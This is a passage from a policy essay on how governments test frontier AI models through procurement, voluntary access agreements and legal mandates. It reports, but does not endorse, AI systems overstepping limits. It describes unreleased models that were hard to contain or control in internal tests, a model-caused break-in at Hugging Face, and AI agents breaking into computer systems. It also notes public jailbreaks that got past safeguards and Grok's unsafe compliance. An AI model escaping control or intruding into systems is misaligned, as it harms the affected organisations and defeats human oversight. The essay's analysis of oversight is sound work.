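This makes termination an instruction from the president, not just an option for a contracting officer. It also covers contracts in which the offending company is only a subcontractor. That could help with the integrator problem, because the agency can put the integrator's whole contract at risk if a developer refuses to cooperate. The integrator then has a strong reason to change developers, and the developer would lose a customer even though it signed nothing with the government.

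Termination under NSPM-11 has the same weakness as any other termination as a way to obtain tests. It also requires a pattern of conduct, which a single refusal would probably not establish. The words "where lawful" matter too, because Lin's ruling shows that a court can undo a termination that officials order for the wrong reason.

### Legal limits on pressing a vendor

The Constitution bars American governments from using their purchasing to punish an unwilling vendor for its speech. The Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that this protection extends to independent contractors. When a government ends or refuses a contract, courts weigh the contractor's right to speak against the government's interest in running its operations well. Judge Lin decided that this test, which is more lenient toward the government, did not apply to Anthropic because a permanent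 ban and a boycott by other companies were exercises of sovereign power rather than purchasing decisions. She added that the government would have lost under either test.

The government's reason for its response matters a great deal when a developer refuses a test. An agency can turn down a developer for refusing. But if the developer has also criticised the agency in public, the agency may have to show that it would have made the same decision without the criticism. That is much harder if officials have attacked the company on social media. At a hearing in the Anthropic case, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional. Lin wrote that the law had already settled the question.

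Fair procedure can also slow the government down. Before officials label an American company a security risk and bar it from contracts, they must generally explain why and let the company respond, unless there is an emergency. The appeals court in Washington accepted that the Pentagon needed to act quickly and could hear Anthropic's response afterwards. Lin saw no emergency, partly because the Pentagon controlled when it would install any new model and could test it first.

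The government is also limited in setting conditions that reach beyond what it is paying for. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court considered a law that required groups to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution before they could receive money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad. The court struck down the requirement for the American groups that had sued. It held that the government could decide which activities its money would support, but could not use the money to control what the groups said outside the programme. In the Anthropic case, TPAF (2026), a taxpayers' group, cited the decision in a brief that accused the government of imposing conditions outside the relevant contracts.

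An agency stays well within this limit when it requires testing of the chatbot it is buying, but it would exceed the limit if it also required the developer to stop lobbying against AI laws. A condition that opens all of a developer's models to testing, including ones the agency will never use, is harder to judge. It reaches far beyond the purchase, but the 2013 decision was about speech, and letting someone run a test is not obviously speech. The developer would have a better argument if it also had to publish statements about its models.

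When federal law leaves states no room to regulate, courts may also strike down purchasing rules that work as regulation. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law against buying from companies that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. The court rejected Wisconsin's argument that it was only choosing its suppliers, because the law punished companies for conduct unrelated to the quality or price of what the state bought. In the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), the court let a Massachusetts agency require contractors on a harbour clean-up to accept a labour agreement for that project, because the agency was trying to finish its own project efficiently, as a private owner might.

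Both cases were decided under federal labour law, which displaces most state rules on the same subject. They would matter much more for AI if Congress barred states from regulating frontier models but left state purchasing alone. A state could then still insist on testing the chatbots it buys, under the reasoning in *Boston Harbor*. Refusing to buy from any developer that had not opened all its models to testing would be much closer to the Wisconsin law. California has already asked for ways to avoid companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. That request also resembles the Wisconsin law, but it would be vulnerable only if a federal law displaced state rules on those subjects. States could therefore most easily defend conditions that cover only the products they buy.

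## What purchasing leaves untested, and whether a buyer can act as overseer

The testing conditions that are easiest to defend in court cover only the product a government is buying. This is a problem for the fifth premise of the argument for substitution, which is that government purchases include the systems that need testing and that buyers will use their testing rights in the public interest. Whether that premise holds depends on which systems a government can test through a purchase and on what buyers want from a test.

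### Which systems a purchase reaches

Purchasing conditions can't cover a consumer product that no agency buys, such as a companion app built on its maker's own model. Will reports that GSA's final clause applies only when the government is buying AI, and without a purchase there is no contract to put the clause in. Officials can still open an account like anyone else. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, found that all four chatbots gave information that could help someone carry out a terrorist attack. A government can therefore do some black-box testing of public products without a purchasing condition, but it gets no deeper access that way, and the company can close the account.

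The government hardly needs to buy access to an open-weight model, since its testers can download the weights and examine them as deeply as their computers and skill allow. A contract could also give testers the developer's training records, but the developer may have no contract with anyone. The main gap is that nobody is required to test these models. White House officials said in August 2026 that the government would review only closed models for security risks, though Will notes that this could change as the technology advances. Testing after the weights are public also comes too late to stop people from using the model.

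When the government buys a special version of a model, a right to test that version only partly covers the one the public uses. Under an agreement that GSA (2025) announced with xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, agencies could upgrade to subscriptions aligned with federal and military security standards. Tests of a special version reveal something about the public one if both use the same model, but the instructions and filters around the model may differ. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic and pro-Hitler content after someone apparently added an instruction to its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its answers. An agency testing a version without that instruction could have found nothing wrong.

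Coverage is also partial when a developer sells only through integrators. The agency can question the finished product, but GSA's final clause extends duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. Suppose the integrator behind a housing chatbot runs a licensed copy of the model on its own servers. The developer never sees an applicant's data, so the clause imposes no duties on it. Nvidia had argued for this approach, writing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That makes sense for protecting data but much less for testing, because the developer is the company that knows how it trained the model and can change it.

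An agency can almost never use purchasing to test a model that is still months from release, because it has nothing to inspect or accept. GSA's clause requires contractors to report some harmful changes, such as weaker safeguards, within seven calendar days, but this applies to products the government already uses. An agency that pays for a model's development could ask to test it during development, but the leading developers fund their frontier models mostly with private money. CAISI's early access to some models does not come from purchases.

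### Models that stay inside the company

The most serious gap is a model that only its developer uses. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies told her that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

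These accounts come from unnamed sources, and outsiders can't check how bad the problem is without access to the models. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Unreleased models were also responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, so a model can harm people outside the company before it has any customers. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

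A purchasing condition does not normally cover an unreleased model that a developer uses only internally, even when the developer is a major federal supplier. GSA's final clause excludes AI that contractors use internally, as long as they do not deliver it to the government or give the government access to it. A contracting officer can make an exception, but would have to explain why an agency buying a chatbot needs to test a different, unreleased model. The developer would also have strong commercial reasons to refuse.

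Purchasing could leave more untested in the future. Mills describes a proposal to keep the most capable models inside the leading companies and give outsiders access through products for science, mathematics and business. A health agency might then buy a drug-discovery service and test the compounds it suggests, but have no right to examine the model itself. A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous to sell will not offer it to agencies either, so purchasing is likely to provide the least access to the models that most need testing.

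### The argument that buyers make poor regulators

Even when governments buy a product, a right to test it helps the public only if someone uses that right well. In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, Sanchez-Graells (2024), a procurement law scholar at the University of Bristol, argues that public buyers are the wrong people to rely on for this. He mainly criticises the British government for leaving the public sector's purchase and use of AI to "regulation by contract" with little guidance. He calls this approach a "regulatory hallucination" because it resembles the plausible but incorrect answers that AI systems give with great confidence.

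Regulation by contract assumes that a purchasing team can control both the vendor and the public body that will use the system. Orla Lynskey's Jotwell review of Sanchez-Graells's paper explains why he doubts this. The team normally works for the body that wants the product. If a housing department wants its chatbot running by spring and a test goes badly, the team can report the result, but it is in a poor position to overrule the department. Once the contract is signed, the department and the vendor can also settle between themselves how to use the system.

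Sanchez-Graells also rejects the assumption that the buyer makes the rules and the vendor follows them. If the contract requires the chatbot to be "fair", someone has to decide how to measure fairness, and a buyer without technical staff will probably adopt an industry standard or let the vendor choose. *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?* discusses workshops that British regulators held with 23 vendors and buyers in autumn 2022. Some vendors complained that competitors won contracts by quoting whichever performance figure looked best. Sanchez-Graells accepts that the sample was small, but the finding fits what American city employees told Johnson and colleagues about their difficulty interpreting vendors' figures.

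*Some further thoughts on setting procurement up to fail* argues that contracts are bad at enforcing standards that nobody can fully measure. A lower price does not make a poor system better, replacing the vendor can be expensive, and a ban on future contracts may come too late. Testing access is easier to enforce, because a right to send a chatbot ten thousand questions is easy to define and the agency will know at once if the vendor blocks them. The difficulty returns when the agency has to decide whether the results are bad enough to act on.

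Buyers who assess their own purchases have a conflict of interest, since they want to use the systems. Sanchez-Graells therefore proposes an independent "AI in the Public Sector Authority" that would set minimum requirements by law and approve public bodies' plans to develop, buy or deploy AI. Bodies that proved they had enough expertise could later earn more freedom.

Such an authority would deal with the conflict of interest, but it would oversee only AI in the public sector. A companion app or a model used only inside OpenAI would be outside its remit. To cover these, legislators would need to give it, or another regulator, power over developers as well.

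### What buyers know, and whose costs they bear

Others have more confidence in buyers. Sanchez-Graells quotes a submission to the British Parliament from BILETA, an association of technology law scholars, which wanted public buyers to insist on testing systems to check vendors' claims about accuracy and bias. A buyer knows what the system is for, while a distant regulator may not. The Pentagon tested Claude on prompts that resembled its real tasks, and the city that evaluated its own gunshot detector knew what it needed the detector to do.

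Buyers can also borrow technical skill. GSA plans to handle testing for agencies that use its USAi platform, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026). This gives federal agencies access to expertise, but it does not make the tester independent of the buyer, because GSA is also trying to get agencies to adopt AI.

The other argument for relying on buyers is that they bear the losses when a product fails, which is true of only some failures. If a chatbot leaks an agency's files, the agency suffers directly, so it has a strong reason to look for the flaw beforehand. But if the housing chatbot wrongly tells people they don't qualify, the applicants lose money and the agency may save some. Lynskey mentions Robodebt, a scheme under which the Australian government wrongly demanded that welfare recipients repay benefits. The government eventually paid for its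 mistake, but only after recipients had lost money.

GAO's review of federal AI purchases lists mostly the buyer's own concerns, such as monitoring performance, obtaining rights to data, increasing competition and coping with models that get worse over time. Tests aimed at these problems can help the public, since a benefits system that works is better for everyone. But these tests are unlikely to show whether the same model would help a stranger carry out a cyberattack.

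Many buyers also do not use their purchasing power to demand oversight. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and concluded that state and local contracts overwhelmingly lack provisions for transparency, fairness and accountability. Some buyers may have asked for such terms and failed to get them, but either way the contracts do not provide the oversight that some hoped for.

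### The emphasis on "unbiased AI"

The federal government has used its buying power most visibly to pursue political neutrality, the subject of M-26-04. A buyer has a fair interest in this, because staff who ask a chatbot about tax policy need accurate answers and the public should not pay for a system that slips in its developer's opinions. But the priority came from a presidential order against "woke AI", not from an assessment of which failures would do the most harm.

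Will reports that GSA's final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with a ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". It instead requires contractors to make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and acknowledge uncertainty. The government kept its right to test for whatever it chooses, including "unsolicited ideological content".

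Officials could use this broad right to look for dangerous abilities in the products they buy, or they could spend all their testing time on political slant. A later administration could use the same wording to search for the opposite slant. An independent regulator would not necessarily choose better, since legislators can give it political priorities too. But if the law fixed the regulator's duties, changing them would take a public vote, whereas GSA could change what it tests for by writing new questions, which it need not disclose.

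### What GSA's tests of Grok changed

GSA's work on Grok is the best available example of a buyer testing a frontier developer's model and finding problems. In summer 2025, Zach Whitman, then GSA's chief AI officer, described the method in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*. Testers planned to question the model with no system prompt, then with an ordinary one, then with a "negative" one. Comparing the answers would help show which behaviour came from the model and which from the system prompt.

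The testers could study Grok 3 without a special agreement with xAI because Microsoft sold the model through its cloud service, Azure, and GSA already had a contract with Microsoft. Their access was black-box, but it gave them more control than an ordinary chat window and was enough to find serious faults.

The results appeared in The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). A GSA team had reported that Grok's failures extended beyond unusual cases and reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that the model too readily followed instructions when it had no added safeguards. The Journal relied partly on unnamed sources but quoted the report directly. Josh Gruenbaum, a GSA official, confirmed that the agency had reviewed xAI's models internally and said it had followed established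 procedures, but he did not confirm the findings.

The tests had some effect. GSA had not made Grok available on USAi by late February 2026, largely because of safety concerns, even though officials had been told to add xAI's logo to the site. But GSA had already signed its agreement in September 2025 to offer Grok to agencies. According to Futurism's summary of the Journal's reporting, the warnings reached the head of GSA.

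The Pentagon also went ahead with plans to put Grok on its AI platform for military staff, and had reportedly agreed to let xAI into classified systems. In a classified review in November 2024, the National Security Agency had found that Grok had security problems that other models, including Claude, did not. The Pentagon's own responsible AI team had also raised concerns. The team's chief, Matthew Johnson, resigned in February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to the Journal's sources.

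The Pentagon may have had defensible reasons. Officials found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games, and a model that is too obedient for the public may be acceptable for trained staff in a closed setting. xAI had also accepted the "all lawful uses" terms that Anthropic rejected. A buyer is entitled to weigh these factors against a bad test result, but its judgement is much harder to trust when the public cannot see the result or the reasons for setting it aside.

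In March 2026 even a senator, Democrat Elizabeth Warren, had to write to Hegseth to find out whether the Pentagon had tested Grok and what it had done about the problems that GSA and the National Security Agency had found (Warren, 2026). An essay on the website of the Yale Journal on Regulation argued that the administration's own rules required agencies to stop using Grok. But those rules gave no outside body the job of enforcing them.

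The Grok case therefore partly supports both Sanchez-Graells and his critics. GSA had the skill to test a leading model, and its staff reported bad news about a product their agency was offering, which delayed one use of it. But the people who wanted the product still decided what to do next, which was his main objection.

### How long purchasing rules last

A change of government can alter a buyer's judgement without any new test. According to the Journal's sources, the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue Grok during the Biden administration, partly because xAI had not tried hard enough to find weaknesses in its own model. In July 2025, under President Trump, the same office awarded xAI a contract. xAI had released newer models by then, so politics may not explain the whole reversal, but the safety concerns remained.

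Purchasing rules can disappear just as quickly. OMB issued its first memorandum devoted to buying AI, M-24-18, in late September 2024. Three days after taking office, Trump ordered OMB to revise it. The memorandum began to apply to new solicitations on March 23, 2025, and OMB replaced it with M-25-22 eleven days later, on April 3. The replacement terms took effect about six months after that.

OMB kept much of the earlier approach, including testing and protection against dependence on one vendor, so some of the work a vendor had done to prepare for M-24-18 would still have been useful. But the episode shows that a memorandum may have little time to change behaviour, even when the next administration agrees with much of it.

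The secure-software attestation rule lasted longer. After hackers used SolarWinds software to get into federal agencies, President Biden ordered stronger security for the software the government buys. From 2022, OMB required agencies to obtain signed statements from software makers that they followed secure development practices. Agencies began collecting the standard form in 2024. In January 2026, OMB withdrew the government-wide requirement and let each agency decide whether to ask for the form.

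This was a mild condition, since the companies only had to vouch for themselves. Requiring them to let outsiders test their products would cost them more and probably attract stronger opposition. But test results would be more useful to agencies than a signature, and that might make officials more willing to defend the rule.

Some purchasing frameworks outlast the administrations that create them, as Tillipman expects federal risk frameworks to. FedRAMP and CMMC both survived changes of president, and both had people with a reason to keep them. FedRAMP saved agencies from repeating each other's security reviews and gave cloud companies that had already paid for approval an advantage over newcomers. CMMC had assessors waiting for work, and formal regulations backed it by the time it reached contracts.

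AI testing could acquire similar defenders if agencies came to rely on shared results and vendors used them to win business. GSA's clause has not reached that stage. It is still a deviation, and the agency has set no date for formal rulemaking. Even making the clause a regulation would not fully protect it. In 2025 federal officials used deviations to set aside much of the Federal Acquisition Regulation before finishing the rulemaking to replace it, and a later administration could do the same to a clause on AI testing.

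## Access agreements that involve no purchase

Purchasing gives a government almost no way to test a model before its release, yet the American government does such testing regularly. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The government bought nothing in exchange, and no law required the developers to take part. An opponent of mandates can therefore accept that purchasing conditions cover too little and still argue that officials can ask developers for the remaining access.

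Whether these agreements support the case for purchasing depends on why developers sign them. If developers hope to win contracts, as Tillipman's account of purchasing pressure would suggest, the government's buying power helps it get access to systems well beyond those it buys. If they have other reasons, CAISI's record is evidence for voluntary cooperation and has little to do with procurement.

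### What an agreement contains and omits

Under the American agreements, developers give their models to CAISI before and after release and do joint research with it. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. None of the contract texts for buying AI guarantees this.

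The developer still decides each time whether to supply such a version. It does not have to sign an agreement, and no announced penalty applies if it signs and then stops cooperating. A spokesperson described the current agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) usually records what the parties intend to do without creating duties a court would enforce.

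Suppose CAISI finds, two weeks before a launch, that a model can help a novice break into a hospital's network. CAISI can tell the developer and warn other agencies, but the developer can still launch on schedule without fixing anything, since NIST describes the aim as "voluntary product improvements". The public may never hear about the finding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the first agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

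### From two developers to five

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. That autumn the American and British institutes tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and published their results after it. The American testers found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most of the cases they tried. The test produced useful public information, but the testers had no power to delay or block the model's release.

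The agreements survived a change of administration. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office, but his administration kept the testing office, renaming it CAISI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that CAISI renegotiated both agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities. The agreements outlasted M-24-18, the Biden administration's purchasing memorandum.

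Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed access agreements on May 5, 2026. The day before, news outlets had reported that the administration was considering requiring new models to get clearance before release. By then CAISI had averaged about two evaluations a month since the first agreements.

*'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported on June 24 that the White House was pressing Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others had. Almost two years after the first agreements, one of the world's largest technology companies still had not signed one, and officials could do little except ask again.

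### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a separate order on frontier models on June 2, 2026. He had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21 but rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its release to selected partners, and the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

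Under the order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), agencies develop a classified benchmark for a model's cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that public release usually comes after the partner phase, so the total delay can exceed 30 days.

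The order sets a maximum of 30 days for testers' access but no minimum. A developer that offered five days would comply, though Charnock and colleagues think even three weeks is often too short. The order requires protection for developers' secrets but sets no minimum depth of access, so access through a chat interface would qualify, as would access to the full weights.

The order also covers only cyber abilities, so testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons still depends on other arrangements, such as CAISI's agreements. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so they can't be set for a model that a developer intends to keep for its own use. The developer could offer such a model to CAISI under an agreement, but nothing obliges it to do so.

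Section 3(c) states that the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security reports that this disclaimer was new in the signed version. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, wrote that the industry still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

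The administration finished the framework in early August, as the order required. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials had also not disclosed the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported, and on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* about what remained unknown.

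The US government invites developers to take part in tests of their AI models' hacking abilities but does not compel them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The framework leaves out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, who said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3. He is right, because voluntary cooperation depends on a developer that wants to cooperate.

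There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but the reasons for keeping the terms of participation secret are much less clear. Without knowing the terms, outsiders cannot tell how much access the testers have or what happens when a model does badly.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, act as outside assessors. This would bring in more expertise but do less for independence from the government, since the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

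### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI also suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and members of Congress began asking why in August, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. It had not resumed by early November. The office may be testing as much as before, but the public can no longer judge its work.

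Its leadership has been unstable too. A director appointed in April lasted only days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The administration has since renamed the office the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials would leave for the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Two former officials then told the Associated Press that the White House had asked remaining staff to report to it informally.

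Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think staff closer to the president could get more attention and more money, which CAISI needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

All this makes the agreements less durable than their survival in 2025 suggested. A memorandum can stay in force even if the office responsible for it loses its staff or independence, or stops publishing regularly.

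### The Joint Commitment and its auditors

After a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems, Trump met the heads of leading AI companies on September 29. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Microsoft, which had signed with CAISI in May, was not among the six.

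The plan had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports the White House's account of what they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
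| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The first deadline requires companies to hire an auditor, but not to let the auditor test anything by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31 for a review of its own documents. FedRAMP, by contrast, has accredited assessors and published controls.

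The commitment has an advantage over both purchasing and the June order because it would give a serious auditor good reason to examine internal models that GSA's clause does not cover. The companies promised controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, which unreleased models have already done. Meta also signed, so the plan extends to a developer that was still resisting CAISI's requests in June.

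### Whether testing has become approval

Some observers think the voluntary system is already a licensing system. Adam Conner makes the fullest case in the Center for American Progress report *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the president has taken control of frontier releases without authority from Congress. His evidence is mainly what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July.

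Anthropic had recently launched Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours in total helping to test its safeguards. On June 12 the US government issued an export control order requiring Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access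 After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Two weeks later OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had planned a wider launch but said it was holding back at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

This is good evidence that officials decided when the public could use at least one new model, since OpenAI gave the government's request as the reason for the delay. It is weaker evidence for a standing system of approval. Both episodes came before the August framework. Anthropic's was a recall that happened despite weeks of government testing, so taking part in the tests did not amount to a licence. No one has shown that developers must now wait for permission before each release. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the June order more cautiously, as "voluntary in form" but backed by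 substantial new institutions, including a government-managed review before release. The Brennan Center (2026), a policy institute, suggests that the ban on foreign users may have previewed how oversight will work in practice.

The secrecy makes it hard to confirm or refute Conner's claim. If the government published the framework and a list of the models it had reviewed, with dates, outsiders could check whether any covered model had gone on sale without the government's agreement.

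The dispute also matters for purchasing because the government stopped Fable with export controls, not with its power as a customer. The power to stop a release does not include a right to test, but a developer that has watched a rival lose its best products overnight may be much more willing to allow testing. American access agreements have therefore been voluntary only in a weak sense since June 2026. CAISI's first 40 evaluations are better evidence of what developers will do without the threat of a blocked release.

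### Britain's voluntary access

Britain has relied on voluntary access for longer. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers supported a plan for governments to test new models before release. The results were disappointing at first. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given the British institute pre-release access, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. The companies reportedly feared setting a precedent for other governments. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

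Access improved considerably after that. Later that year the institute took part in joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 OpenAI described giving its testers unreleased prototypes of safeguards against biological misuse, along with a helpful-only model. By June 2026 the institute was helping to test Fable before its launch. This is deeper access than any of the contract texts provides, and Britain obtained it from American companies that it had no power to compel.

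But developers have not always kept to the plan. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and told TIME magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its safety commitments. Google denied the accusation, and the institute had no legal remedy.

Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, and in July 2024 the new government said it would seek to legislate. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wanted to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the plan, partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration. The government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Voluntary access may have made a bill seem less urgent, since the institute was already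 testing important models.

### Why developers agree

The hope of winning government contracts is an obvious motive for signing these agreements. Fenwick notes that the federal government is a significant customer for many developers. The five companies with CAISI agreements in May 2026 all had federal business or had recently lost it, while Meta, which sells much less software to governments, held out longer. This pattern fits the purchasing argument, but the five also train most of the leading closed models in the United States, so they had more to fear from regulation and more to learn from expert testers.

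The dates of the agreements fit well with the explanation that developers signed them because they feared legislation. OpenAI and Anthropic announced theirs in August 2024, just as California's legislature was passing a safety bill that OpenAI opposed and Newsom later vetoed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed his company's agreement and said it was important for testing to happen at the national level. The May 2026 agreements came a day after the reports about compulsory clearance. Agreements like these take time to negotiate, so the timing may be partly coincidence. Still, a developer has a better argument against a law if it can point to voluntary tests.

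Developers also get free help from people with unusual skills. In 2025 CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use a computer on its owner's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take control of the systems the agent could reach, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws within one business day. A private security firm would have charged for this work. But some in the industry wanted the June order's window cut to 14 days, which suggests that developers welcome testing much less once it might delay a launch.

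Agreeing to testing can also improve a company's reputation, because the company can tell customers and investors that government experts examined its model, even if nobody outside knows what they found. This may partly explain why companies signed a Joint Commitment with no means of enforcement. The heads of several companies appeared beside the president and talked about safety while giving up little in the short term.

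After the recall of Fable, fear of what officials can do with their existing powers became an important fifth motive. This fear is easy to mistake for the hope of winning contracts, because the same government holds those powers and awards the contracts.

### Evidence that could separate the motives

Companies rarely explain their real reasons, and several motives can operate at once. But each one predicts something different about when developers would give more access or less:

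| Motive | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Hope of contracts | Access deepens when agencies start to reward it, and shrinks when a developer loses federal business |
| Fear of legislation | Offers follow the progress of bills and weaken after the bills fail |
| Free expert testing | The most skilled testers get the most access, even abroad and without publicity |
| Reputation | Developers lose interest when nobody announces the tests |
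| Fear of other powers | Access deepens after the government acts against a rival, even among companies that sell it nothing |

In February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company still worked with the US government for weeks that spring to test Fable's safeguards, which suggests that it did not share its models mainly to win contracts. The evidence is imperfect, because a court had blocked the wider ban in March and Anthropic may have hoped to win its customers back. But the company was suing the government at the time, and federal contracts had provided very little of its revenue.

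The timing of the first agreements also suggests that contracts were not the main motive. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, almost a year before their Pentagon contracts. No large federal contract depended on the agreements, though the companies may have been thinking of future sales.

Britain buys far less AI than the American government, yet developers have given its institute some of their deepest access. That access seems better explained by the value of skilled testers than by the hope of sales. The evidence is mixed, though, because the memorandum OpenAI signed with the British government in July 2025 covered both closer work with the institute and possible uses of OpenAI's products in public services.

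The most useful new evidence would come from some agencies starting to give bidders credit for CAISI testing. Researchers could then compare how much access developers offered before and after the change, and whether those competing for the contracts offered more than other developers. CAISI would have to record how long it had each model and what its testers could see. It could publish this information without revealing test results.

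## What direct legal mandates provide

A direct mandate applies whether or not a company agrees to it, whereas a developer can leave an access agreement and a vendor can decline to bid. But legislators may require only documents, and officials may never use their stronger powers, so mandates have to meet the same four tests as purchasing.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the clearest legal right now in force to test frontier models. It makes the European Commission, the EU's executive, the sole supervisor of companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the Commission's AI Office carries out that supervision.

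Article 91 lets the Commission request the technical documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, along with any other information it needs to check their compliance. It does not give officials a right to test AI systems. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the AI Office the right to test models. The Office can evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying, but only if the documents it obtained were insufficient. It can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate "systemic risks", meaning dangers large enough to affect the EU as a whole, and it can do this without first finding the documents insufficient. In both cases it must consult a board of member-state representatives. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

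Suppose the Commission's scientific panel warns that a new chatbot can help a novice break into a hospital's network. The AI Office could appoint experts and order the developer to give them access to the chatbot by a set date. It could do this without a contract, whether or not any European government had bought the chatbot.

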